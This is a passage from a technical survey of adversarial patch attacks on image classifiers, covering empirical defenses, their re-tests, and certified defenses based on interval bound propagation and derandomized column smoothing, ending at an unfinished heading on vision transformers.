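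where L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class y a lower probability. One term covers the worst patch and the other covers the clean image. In place of the worst patch, the training uses the best one that a short search can find.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained networks on images containing an adversarial rectangle. To save time, they first slid a plain gray rectangle over each image to find where it did the most harm, then optimized the pixels at that position. They tested the defense on 40 stop signs with simulated stickers. The undefended network labeled 25% of the attacked signs correctly, compared with 42.5% for a network trained against faint changes and 90.5% for the one trained on rectangles. Training on rectangles lowered accuracy on clean signs of all kinds from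 98.7% to 92.5%.

Another experiment used a network trained to recognize ten people's faces. Against a patch covering 10% of the picture, the defense raised the network's accuracy from 41.2% to 97.8%, with no loss on clean images. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the patches were universal rather than designed for each image.

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, used the harder test, an attack that designs a patch for each image and also moves it, two pixels at a time, in whichever direction increases the loss. The patches were 8 by 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and had to stay outside the central 10 by 10 pixels so they would not hide the object. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.2% to about 89.5% on German road signs. Accuracy on clean images did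 not fall on either dataset. Training on patches with random contents left CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at 0.1%.

The accuracy Rao and colleagues measured depended on how hard they tried to break the network. It was 75.6% when they used 50 steps per attack and three random starting points, but fell to 54.9% when they used up to 1,000 steps and 33 starting points.

It can also be hard to tell when an attack has run long enough. On another of their networks, trained with randomly placed patches, accuracy was 83.6% after 10 attack steps, 81.9% after 100, and 42.8% after 1,000. A tester who stopped at 100 might reasonably have concluded that more steps would make little difference.

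### Limiting the length of feature vectors

Yu and colleagues started from how a patch changes a network's features. They treated the numbers at each location as a vector, with its length given by the L2 norm. They found that a universal patch produces very long vectors at its own location, which can dominate the average that determines the label. In ResNet-50 the effect grows with depth. The change caused by the patch was about as long as an average clean vector near the input, and 3.4 times as long in the last layers.

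Their defense, feature-norm clipping, shortens long vectors at several depths:

g = (f / ‖f‖) · min( ‖f‖, α · m )

Here f is the vector at one location, ‖f‖ is its norm, m is the average norm over all locations, and α is a constant, usually between 1.0 and 1.1. If the average norm is 10 and α is 1.1, a vector of length 60 shrinks to 11 and keeps its direction. Vectors shorter than 11 stay as they are.

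The attacks used to test the clipping defense took the clipping into account. On ImageNet, clipping raised ResNet-50's accuracy against universal patches covering 5% of the image from 0.3% to about 59.5%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 73.3%. Clipping adds about 5% to the computation and no weights to train.

They also compared clipping with the training method of Wu and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 46.9% with the training alone, 54.7% with clipping alone and 68.0% with both, so the two methods seem to address partly different weaknesses.

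The ImageNet figure also depends on the attack. With a slightly stricter setting of α, accuracy was 58.3% against universal patches and 50.6% against patches designed for a single image. Yu and colleagues say they don't know why the defense still works so well in the second case. Clipping alone doesn't certify a prediction, because the shortened vectors may still favor the wrong class. Clipped BagNet, a certified defense, instead limits local logits in a network with small receptive fields.

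### Defenses and re-tests from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent re-test, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), covers object detectors instead of classifiers. It compared 11 defenses using 94 types of patches and 11 detectors. It measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. Patches designed to hide people reduced the average score to 30.7. The NutNet defense raised it to 76.5, and Local Gradient Smoothing to 71.6.

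Those patches targeted undefended detectors, so Local Gradient Smoothing still looked good five years after Chiang and colleagues had broken it on classifiers. Attacks that Zheng and colleagues designed against the defenses could substantially bypass them. Defenses with complex or random components held up relatively well, as did those based on properties that all patches share.

Patches also don't have to be conspicuous, which is a problem for defenses that find and remove them. Dutta and Zhang (2025) report in *IAP* that much less visible patches made several recent defenses of this kind ineffective.

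*PatchBlock* (2026), a new classifier defense light enough for small devices such as cameras, reports 68.65% accuracy under attack, compared with 60% for an earlier defense called Jujutsu and 59.6% for feature-norm clipping. The 59.6% figure matches one that Yu and colleagues measured with an attack designed against their defense, so the comparison is fair only if the attack on PatchBlock was designed against PatchBlock.

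*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines adversarial training with a step that separates an image into coarse and fine patterns. On ImageNet, with patches covering 10% of the image, the combination beat adversarial training alone for every target class tested. But the defense succeeds in this test whenever an attack misses its target class, even if the classifier gives another wrong label, so the share of images classified correctly may be lower.

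The choice of patch positions can also make a defense look better than it is. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) takes the ten patches that Pintor and colleagues published and pastes them at every second pixel position, in three sizes, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This is far more thorough than testing the corners or a few random places, but it still covers only ten patches, none designed for the image or the defense under test.

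### From broken defenses to proofs

Chiang and colleagues concluded from their results that patch defenses should come with guarantees. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Testing a defense with attacks gives only an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attacker.
2. For patch defenses, this bound has often been far too high.
3. The tests don't reveal how much too high it is.
4. A real attacker can study a defense and search for longer than its designers did.
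5. Anyone who has to rely on a defense therefore needs a lower bound, and only a proof can give one.

Premise 1 is true by definition. The evidence for premise 2 is strong for defenses that find and remove patches, whose accuracy fell close to zero in some re-tests. It is weaker for adversarial training and feature-norm clipping, whose accuracy also fell under stronger attacks but stayed above 50% in the main tests by Rao and Yu. The best support for premise 3 is the network whose accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 100 attack steps but had halved by 1,000 steps.

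Whether premise 4 holds depends on the application. An attacker with a printer and no access to the model may be unable to carry out the attacks that broke Local Gradient Smoothing, so a broken defense can still stop some attackers. But a bank or a carmaker can't assume that all its attackers will be this limited.

The conclusion is reasonable for anyone who must plan for a capable attacker, but a certified defense doesn't necessarily protect more images. A defense with a true robust accuracy of 70% and no proof is better than one with a true robust accuracy of 50% and a certified accuracy of 40%. But users of the first defense can't measure the 70%, and Local Gradient Smoothing looked just as good before Chiang and colleagues tested it.

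The clearest practical advantage of defenses without proofs is speed. An adversarially trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one, and feature-norm clipping is nearly as fast. By contrast, Saxena and colleagues ran their network 666 times per image when testing a certified defense, and used only 2,000 of the 12,630 available road signs. But some uncertified defenses are also slow. PAD, one of the strongest in the first round of tests by Zheng and colleagues, takes about 30 seconds per image.

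These defenses also had better clean accuracy than certified ones, especially at first. The defense Rao and colleagues built lost no clean accuracy, and they considered the early certified results too weak for most practical uses, even against patches of 2 by 2 or 5 by 5 pixels. The advantage has shrunk as certified defenses, such as the one Saxena and colleagues tested on road signs, have improved.

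Defenders can also target attacks that existing proofs don't cover. A certificate holds only for a stated size and number of patches, so it doesn't cover a larger patch or an extra one. Zhao and Stamm designed their defense for several stickers at once, and *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) assumes that the defender knows neither the position nor the size of the patch. Wu and colleagues found that training on rectangles also helped against adversarial eyeglass frames, which aren't rectangular. Such results are useful where no proof is available, but a wider threat model gives an attacker more options, which makes it harder for a tester to try enough of them.

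Wu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether anyone could certify a classifier against adversarial rectangles, and whether a certified classifier would work as well in practice as one trained with their method. Chiang and colleagues gave the first such certificate in the same paper in which they broke the two earlier defenses.

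## The first certificate, from interval bounds

Chiang and colleagues use interval bound propagation to calculate, for each class, a range that its score cannot leave, whatever the attacker paints on the patch. If the correct class's range lies entirely above all the others, the patch cannot change the label. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, had used the method to train classifiers that resist faint changes to every pixel, and Chiang and colleagues adapted it to patches.

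### From pixel ranges to score ranges

The calculation starts with the patch in one position and pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1. Each pixel under the patch gets the range 0 to 1, because the attacker may set it to anything. Every other pixel keeps its known value, so its range has no width. The computer then finds a range for every feature in the network, layer by layer.

For a linear layer, which includes convolutions, it is easiest to describe a range by its center μ and its radius r, which is half its width. If the layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds constants b, the new centers and radii are

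μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the table of weights with all minus signs removed. The lowest possible value is μ′ − r′ and the highest is μ′ + r′. The minus signs don't matter for the radius because a weight of −2 stretches a range as much as a weight of 2.

Between linear layers, most networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. For example, the range −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3.

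Here is an invented example with one linear layer, two classes, and an image of two pixels with values x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5. The attacker may replace either pixel, and the scores are

A = x₁ + 3x₂ + 1

B = −x₁ + 4x₂

Class A is correct and wins by 3.3 to 1.2. If the patch covers the first pixel, the centers are 0.5 and 0.5 and the radii are 0.5 and 0. The center of A's score is then 0.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 3, and its radius is 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 = 0.5. Repeating this for B and for the other position gives:

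| Patch covers | Score of A | Score of B | Lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| first pixel | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| second pixel | 1.8 to 4.8 | −0.8 to 3.2 | 1.6 to 2.6 |

With the patch on the first pixel, A's lowest score is above B's highest, so the label is safe. With the patch on the second pixel, the two ranges overlap, so comparing them doesn't show that the label is safe. But A has its lowest score, 1.8, only if the second pixel is 0, and B has its highest, 3.2, only if that pixel is 1, so the two can't happen together. Subtracting B's formula from A's before computing bounds gives A a lead of 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, which is at least 1.6 at this position. The label is therefore safe at both positions. Gowal and colleagues do this subtraction in the last layer of their networks, but the subtraction can't recover information lost in earlier layers.

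### A separate proof for every position

One calculation can't cover all patch positions, because giving every pixel the range 0 to 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. The computer has to repeat the calculation for every position, 784 times for a 5-by-5 patch on CIFAR-10 and 37,249 times for a 32-by-32 patch on a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph. Each calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take almost 1.9 billion calculations.

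*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) criticizes the method for requiring this much computation. Only the certificate requires it, though, and labeling an image still takes one ordinary run of the network.

Checking the patch positions one by one is hard to avoid. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, reuse work between positions. They prove that the label cannot change for any feature values within a box at an early layer. If the values a patch can produce at that layer fit inside the box, the calculation for that position can stop. With 2-by-2 patches, about 94% of positions fit on MNIST but only about 34% on CIFAR-10, and the whole procedure ran 1.2 to 2 times faster.

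*Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) treats the patch's position as an unknown in a single optimization problem. The method verified up to 91% of 100 MNIST images, but only for small fully connected networks and one wrong class at a time. It also assumed that the attacker could make only limited changes within one of a fixed set of four-pixel blocks, whereas a real patch can straddle two blocks and change its pixels completely.

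### Training with a few positions

Interval bounds are nearly useless on an ordinarily trained network because the ranges become too wide, so the network has to learn weights that keep them narrow. Gowal and colleagues add a second term to the training loss, calculated from the worst case the ranges allow, in which the correct class gets its lowest score and every other class its highest. They also start with ranges of zero width and widen them gradually, because training is otherwise unstable. Chiang and colleagues widen the ranges of the pixels under the patch in the same way, reaching the full range after 61 passes through the training images for MNIST and 121 for CIFAR-10.

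The most thorough version calculates the ranges for every patch position on every training image and trains on the worst case. Chiang and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a few random positions per image. The other trains a second network, a U-Net, to predict the positions where the correct class will have the smallest guaranteed lead, and uses those. A U-Net suits this task because it produces an output for each location in an image.

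Both shortcuts apply only to training. Certifying an image requires proving that no position works for the attacker, so every position must be checked. One of Fischer and colleagues' MNIST networks passed the test at 97.0% of individual positions, but only 81.0% of images passed at all 729.

Chiang and colleagues measured the following results for 5-by-5 patches. All rows except the last are averages over three small networks.

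| Images | Positions used in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | all 576 | 92.0% | 60.4% | 8.4 |
| MNIST | 10 random | 95.6% | 49.6% | 0.3 |
| MNIST | 10 from the U-Net | 95.0% | 53.1% | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | all 784 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 random | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 from the U-Net | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
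| CIFAR-10, larger network | 20 random | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |

The hours in the table are for a single graphics processor, except that the 8.4 hours for MNIST with all positions were probably on four. The paper's appendix lists times for the three MNIST networks with all positions that average 33.6 hours, exactly four times the figure in the table.

For a given network, training with all positions gave the best certified accuracy, but the shortcuts made it practical to train a larger network. Training that network with all positions would have taken almost 15 days. With 20 random positions, training took 15.4 hours, and the network certified more images than any of the small ones. The U-Net helped slightly on the small networks, but on the large one it certified 29.6% of images, compared with 30.3% for random positions.

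Chiang and colleagues also tried merging the ranges of neighboring positions after the first layer, so that later layers had fewer ranges to process. Merging 16 positions at a time cut one MNIST network's training time from 16.3 to 10.2 hours, but its certified accuracy fell from 59.7% to 38.3%.

### How good the results were

The 30.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was low, but it was guaranteed. Even the smaller networks' certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking under Chiang and colleagues' attacks. Within months, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against the same patches, although interval bounds still did better on MNIST.

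The certified figure on CIFAR-10 is low largely because clean accuracy is low. The proofs covered similar shares of the correctly labeled images on both datasets, about 63% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on MNIST. But certified training cut the larger network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47.8%, from around 89% with ordinary training. Against smaller, 2-by-2 patches, the same design kept a clean accuracy of 65.8% and certified 51.9% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best small network certified 91.6% of MNIST images.

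### Other shapes and scattered pixels

A proof for squares covers only shapes that fit inside the square. Chiang and colleagues therefore took networks trained on square patches and calculated new certificates for other shapes. With patches of 25 pixels, the certified accuracy was:

| Images | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
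| CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

The rectangle figures are for the worst of several proportions, some with slightly more than 25 pixels. The protection carried over almost completely on CIFAR-10, even to lines one pixel wide, but on MNIST a line cut certified accuracy nearly in half. A defender who expects long, thin patches should probably include them in training.

The last experiments, which Chiang and colleagues call preliminary, let the attacker change any k pixels, whether or not they are adjacent. There are about 15.6 billion ways to choose four pixels of an MNIST image, too many to check one by one. Instead, for each feature in the first layer, the method adds up the k largest absolute weights and widens the feature's range by that sum in both directions. No choice of k pixels can move the feature further than this, so one calculation covers every choice.

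A fully connected network reached 90.8% certified accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who could change any four pixels. Those four pixels could form a 2-by-2 patch, so the certificate also covers a patch of that size in all 729 positions. One calculation therefore gave nearly the same certified accuracy as checking each position separately. With ten pixels, certified accuracy was 86.8% on MNIST and 25.6% on CIFAR-10.

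Convolutional networks did much worse, with 75.9% on MNIST for four pixels, probably because the calculation picks the worst pixels separately for each feature. A convolutional feature with a 3-by-3 window depends on only nine pixels, and the bound assumes that four of them are corrupted in every window at once, which no attacker limited to four pixels could achieve.

### Why the bounds are loose

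Interval bounds record how far each feature can move but not which features move together. Suppose two features both equal the same pixel, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −1 to 1. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small network in which the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the correct one. Interval bounds allow it to score as much as 0.6 above, so they can't certify the label even though it is safe.

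These errors build up from layer to layer. Mao and colleagues proved that in networks with random starting weights and no ReLUs, the ranges become exponentially looser with depth. With two layers and 500 hidden features, the calculated ranges are about 18 times too wide on average. They saw the same trend in experiments on networks with ReLUs.

Training removes much of this looseness. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their certified networks with 5-by-5 patches, empirical accuracy was only about four percentage points above certified accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Sharper proofs could therefore have raised the certified accuracy of those networks by at most about four points.

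The drawback of training with interval bounds is lower clean accuracy. For the bounds to be exact in a two-layer network without ReLUs, all the paths from a given input to a given output must push that output in the same direction. With ten inputs and ten outputs, for instance, training can freely choose whether an input raises or lowers an output for only 19 of the 100 input-output pairs. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 for changes of at most 2/255 per pixel. Clean accuracy was 81.2% with adversarial training and 63.0% with interval bounds. They did not test patches, but the arithmetic after the first layer is the same.

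Researchers have not found a way around this trade-off. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best certified training methods against faint changes still rely on interval bounds, and that the resulting networks are still far less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks.

On ImageNet, interval bounds reduce accuracy, in addition to having to cover 37,249 patch positions. Gowal and colleagues used them to train a network on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, allowing changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. Its clean accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 51.2% after ordinary training, and its certified accuracy was 6.1%. Changes that small are too faint to see, whereas a patch can turn a black pixel white. Chiang and colleagues thought their own defense was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

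## Derandomized smoothing, a vote over mostly hidden images

Interval bounds track a patch's effect through a network and become looser with every layer. Smoothing defenses avoid this because they use only the labels that the network outputs. They make many copies of the image, called ablations, each with a different small part visible and the rest hidden. A network called the base classifier labels each ablation, and the defense outputs the most common label. A small patch is hidden in most ablations, so it can change only a limited number of votes. If the winning label leads by enough votes, no patch of that size can change the result.

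### Why scattered pixels work badly against patches

The idea began as a defense against attackers who may change any ρ pixels, wherever they are. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide all but k randomly chosen pixels. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier gives a particular label to a random ablation of image x. If the attacked image x′ differs from x in at most ρ pixels, then

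|p(x′) − p(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

Here d is the number of pixels in the image and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. The fraction is the probability that a random choice misses every altered pixel, in which case the ablations of x and x′ are identical and the base classifier gives them the same label. Only the other choices, whose share is Δ, can lead to different labels. A label with a probability above 0.5 + Δ on the clean image therefore keeps more than half the votes under attack.

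On MNIST, with 45 of 784 pixels visible, the defense labeled 96.7% of the images correctly and certified at least half of them against changes to any eight pixels. Δ is about 0.38 for eight pixels, but a 5-by-5 patch has 25 pixels, which raises Δ to about 0.78. The correct label would then need a probability above 1.28, which is impossible. Leaving only 20 pixels visible lowers Δ for this patch to about 0.48, but the base classifier would still have to label more than 98% of the ablations correctly.

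Levine and Feizi tested this defense against 5-by-5 patches. It certified at most 7.6% of MNIST images, with five pixels visible, and 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images, with 25 visible. It certified no CIFAR-10 images with 50 pixels visible.

The certificate is weak because it covers every arrangement of 25 altered pixels, although the pixels in a patch are always adjacent. Levine and Feizi illustrate the waste with an image of 8 by 8 pixels, a 3-by-3 patch and four visible pixels. If the four are scattered at random, the probability that at least one lies in the patch is

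1 − C(55, 4) / C(64, 4) ≈ 0.463

If the four visible pixels form a 2-by-2 block, the block touches the patch in 16 of its 64 possible positions, a probability of 0.25. Each visible pixel has a 9-in-64 chance of lying in the patch whether or not they form a block. But adjacent pixels tend to fall inside the patch together, so the patch appears in fewer ablations.

### Blocks and columns

Levine and Feizi turned this observation into two defenses. Block smoothing shows the base classifier one square of s × s pixels and hides the rest. Column smoothing shows one vertical band, s pixels wide and as tall as the image. A block or column that would extend past the edge of the image continues on the opposite side, so an image h pixels high and w pixels wide has h × w blocks and w columns.

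Columns also show the base classifier more pixels while exposing it to the patch less often. A column one pixel wide in a CIFAR-10 image has 32 pixels, and a 5-by-5 patch touches 5 of the 32 columns, or 16%. If the classifier instead sees 25 scattered pixels, part of the patch is visible in about 46% of the ablations. The defense had higher clean accuracy with columns, 72.6% compared with 68.3%, and certified 50.9% of the images.

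The base classifier must distinguish hidden pixels from visible ones. Painting hidden pixels black would make them look like real black pixels, so Levine and Feizi store each gray pixel of brightness v as the pair (v, 1 − v). White becomes (1, 0), black becomes (0, 1), and a hidden pixel is (0, 0), which matches no real shade. Color images get six numbers per pixel instead of three. The encoding mattered little in Levine and Feizi's tests with scattered pixels, where filling the hidden pixels with the average color instead lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

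The network trains on ablations, with a new randomly chosen block or column for each batch of images. At test time, it runs on every possible ablation of the image. Levine and Feizi convert its logits to probabilities with softmax and count a vote for every class whose probability reaches a threshold θ, usually 0.3. If a column gives "cat" 0.45, "dog" 0.35 and eight other classes 0.025 each, both "cat" and "dog" get a vote. If every class is below 0.3, the network abstains on that column.

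Abstention greatly improved certified accuracy on MNIST. Columns beside a digit are often entirely black, and a network that must always vote for its top class will assign them all to the same arbitrary class. With columns two pixels wide, certified accuracy on the validation images was 53.2% with the abstention threshold and 19.2% without it. On CIFAR-10, where any strip of a photograph contains some information, the threshold added less than one percentage point.

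### The proof

Let n(c, x) be the number of ablations of image x that produce a vote for class c. The class with the most votes becomes the label, and in a tie the class that comes first in a fixed list wins. The guarantee for block smoothing is that the label stays c under every m-by-m patch if, for every other class c′,

n(c, x) ≥ n(c′, x) + 1[c > c′] + 2(m + s − 1)²

The bracket equals 1 if c comes after c′ in the list and 0 otherwise. For column smoothing, the condition is

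n(c, x) ≥ n(c′, x) + 1[c > c′] + 2(m + s − 1)

The proof for columns has four steps:

1. Suppose the patch covers horizontal positions i to i + m − 1. A column s pixels wide touches it only if the column starts somewhere from i − s + 1 to i + m − 1. That range contains m + s − 1 starting positions.
2. All other columns look the same in the clean and attacked images, so their votes can't change.
3. A column contributes at most one vote to any class. The attacker can therefore take at most m + s − 1 votes from class c and add at most m + s − 1 to class c′, which reduces the lead of c by at most twice that number.
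4. If the lead was exactly 2(m + s − 1), the two classes may end in a tie. Class c wins it if it comes first in the list. If it comes second, it needs one more vote, which the bracket supplies.

The proof for blocks differs only in the first step. A block touches the patch when its horizontal and vertical positions each fall in a range of m + s − 1 values, so (m + s − 1)² blocks touch the patch.

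On CIFAR-10, a 5-by-5 patch can affect 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 votes when the columns are four pixels wide. The correct class therefore needs a lead of at least 16. Suppose it has 24 votes and a rival has the other 8. The worst attack moves eight votes to the rival and ties them at 16, so the image is certified only if the correct class comes before the rival in the list of classes, whose order breaks ties.

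On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used images 299 pixels wide, columns 25 pixels wide and a 42-by-42 patch. The patch can change up to 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of the 299 votes, so the correct class needs a lead of 132. If every column votes for one of two classes, at least 216 must vote for the correct one, although each shows only about 8% of the photograph. The correct class had the required lead on 13.9% of the ImageNet test images.

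The condition is stricter than necessary because it assumes that every exposed column currently votes for the correct class, when some may already vote for the rival. Metzen and Yatsura showed that counting the actual votes at each patch position can certify more images, and the PatchGuard defense gets a tighter certificate by masking suspicious votes.

### What removing the randomness gains

There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so Levine and Feizi had to estimate the vote from 10,000 random ablations per image, and each certificate holds with only 95% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 columns of a given width, so the base classifier can label all of them. The method is called "derandomized" because this replaces random sampling with an exact vote, which gives a certificate with no chance of error.

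An exact count also allows a less demanding test. The randomized version estimates only the winner's share of the vote and assumes a single rival has the rest. For a 5-by-5 patch and four-pixel columns, that test requires the winner to have more than 75% of the vote, or at least 25 of 32 columns. If the correct class has 20 votes and four other classes have three each, it fails the randomized test. But it leads every rival by 17 votes, so no 5-by-5 patch can change the label.

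Levine and Feizi compared the versions on validation images with 5-by-5 patches, using the best column width for each:

| Images | Random sampling | All columns, one vote each | All columns, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.3% | 22.2% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 57.4% | 58.1% |

Removing the randomness alone raised certified accuracy by six or seven percentage points. Most of this gain probably comes from the less demanding test, because 10,000 samples drawn from about 30 possible columns already give very accurate estimates of the shares.

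### Results on small images

Wider columns let the base classifier see more of the picture but expose more votes to the patch. For 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's validation results were:

| Column width | Votes exposed, of 32 | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
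| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Even with the widest columns in the table, the votes were nearly unanimous on 45% of the images.

On the CIFAR-10 test images, clean accuracy was 83.8% and certified accuracy was 57.6%, so smoothing certified about 69% of its correct predictions, slightly more than the 63% for interval bounds. It certified more images mainly because it classified more of them correctly. Training took 2.5 hours, compared with 15.4 hours for interval bounds on the same GPU model.

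MNIST was harder for smoothing. Its certified accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 60.4% for interval bounds, although its clean accuracy was higher, at 96.5% compared with 92.0%. A strip two pixels wide often doesn't show enough to tell one digit from another, and the blank columns on either side of the digit don't help the correct answer build a lead in the vote. Rows and single blocks did worse than columns, certifying 45.3% and 44.0% of the validation images. Showing two small blocks at once certified 43.4%, so combining views from different parts of the digit didn't help either.

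The patch size is used only in the final comparison of votes, so one trained network can provide certificates for many sizes. The best column width hardly changed with patch size. A defender can label an image without knowing the patch size, but needs an upper limit on it to issue a certificate.

Levine and Feizi also attacked column smoothing on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Counting votes hides the information a step-by-step search needs, much as masking did in the defenses Chiang and colleagues broke. The attack therefore optimized the average of the softmax probabilities over all columns and checked after every step whether the actual vote had changed. It tried 80 random starting patches per image, with 150 steps each. Accuracy under attack stayed above the certified bound, as the certificate guarantees, and was much higher than an undefended network's.

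However, the smoothed classifier was somewhat less accurate than the undefended one against faint changes to the whole image. The patch certificate does not apply to such an attack because it alters every column.

### Wide, flat patches

A column certificate depends on the patch's width but not its height. Metzen and Yatsura pointed out that an attacker can exploit this with a wide, flat patch. On CIFAR-10, a strip 24 pixels wide and one pixel high has slightly less area than a 5-by-5 square. With four-pixel columns, the strip can affect 24 + 4 − 1 = 27 of the 32 votes, so certification would require an impossible lead of 54 votes. A patch 12 pixels wide and two pixels high can affect 15 votes and requires a lead of 30, which is possible but rare with columns this narrow. In their tests, both shapes reduced the certified accuracy of column smoothing to nearly zero.

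The same limit applies to large squares. No lead can exceed the total number of votes, so a certificate is impossible once a patch can affect more than half of them. In *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) conclude from this that column smoothing cannot certify any patch wider than half the image. The limit is lower still because the column's width also counts, and with four-pixel columns on CIFAR-10, the widest patch that can be certified is 13 pixels.

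The attack may still fail, because the one-pixel strip alters at most four of the 128 pixels in any column, and the base classifier may often label the column correctly. But the proof counts every column the strip touches as misclassified.

Metzen and Yatsura don't count column smoothing as a general patch defense because they see no reason for an attacker to prefer squares. This is a fair objection for physical attacks, since a strip of tape is as easy to apply as a square sticker. The certificate is still valid for the squares it was designed for. Using rows instead of columns wouldn't solve the problem, because a tall, thin patch could then affect most of the votes.

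Block smoothing is less sensitive to the patch's shape. A patch a pixels wide and b pixels high touches at most (a + s − 1)(b + s − 1) blocks. With 12-by-12 blocks on CIFAR-10, a 5-by-5 patch can change 256 of the 1,024 votes. The 24-by-1 strip touches blocks at all 32 horizontal positions but only 12 vertical ones, so it can change 384 votes. The correct class then needs a lead of 768 votes instead of 512, which is difficult but possible.

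Against square patches on CIFAR-10, blocks were nearly as good as columns, with a best certified accuracy of 56.1% on Levine and Feizi's validation images. The main drawback of blocks is that the network has to run 1,024 times per image instead of 32. Metzen and Yatsura report that certifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 788 seconds with blocks and 28 seconds with columns. A 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph would need 50,176 runs with blocks.

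### Vision transformers as the base classifier

The number of images that smoothing can certify depends on how well the base classifier labels an image from a narrow strip of it. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaced the usual ResNet with a vision transformer and kept the voting and the proof the same.

There were two reasons to expect a transformer to do better than a convolutional network. In a convolutional network, information from the top and bottom of a column is combined only after many layers, and the network also processes the hidden pixels around the column. In a transformer, attention connects all the visible parts in the first layer and can give the hidden parts little weight.

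This is consistent with the finding of Gu and colleagues that a patch fools a transformer more easily than a similar ResNet. The certificate already counts every ablation that shows any part of the patch as lost, however easily the patch fools the network there, so what matters is the network's accuracy on the ablations without the patch.

The comparison below uses ViT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, and ResNet-50, which has 26 million. Salman and colleagues trained both on 19-pixel-wide columns of ImageNet images and tested them on 224-by-224 images with 32-by-32 patches. "Step" is the distance between the starts of neighboring columns.

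| Base classifier | Column width in test | Step | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 1 | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 37 | 1 | 57.8% | 19.0% |
| ViT-S | 19 | 1 | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| ViT-S | 37 | 1 | 67.1% | 30.7% |
| ViT-S | 19 | 5 | 63.1% | 31.1% |
| ViT-S | 19 | 10 | 62.2% | 30.3% |

With everything else equal, the transformer's certified accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher, and a larger transformer, ViT-B, reached 38.3%. On CIFAR-10 with 4-by-4 patches, replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-S raised certified accuracy from 59.0% to 63.8%.

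Part of the gap on ImageNet comes from the choice of column width. When Salman and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on columns 37 pixels wide, its certified accuracy rose to about 27%, six points below the best result for ViT-S. With a suitable width for each network, the transformer still has a clear advantage, but the gap is about half as large.

The ResNets also tended to memorize the training images, even though they were never shown a whole one. Levine and Feizi had found the same problem in their work with scattered pixels. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, their base classifier correctly labeled 99.3% of ablated training images but only 74.1% of ablated test images. Salman and colleagues stopped training before this overfitting became severe, which they say substantially improved the ResNet results. They also found the special code for hidden pixels unnecessary and set those pixels to zero.

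#### Leaving out the hidden tokens

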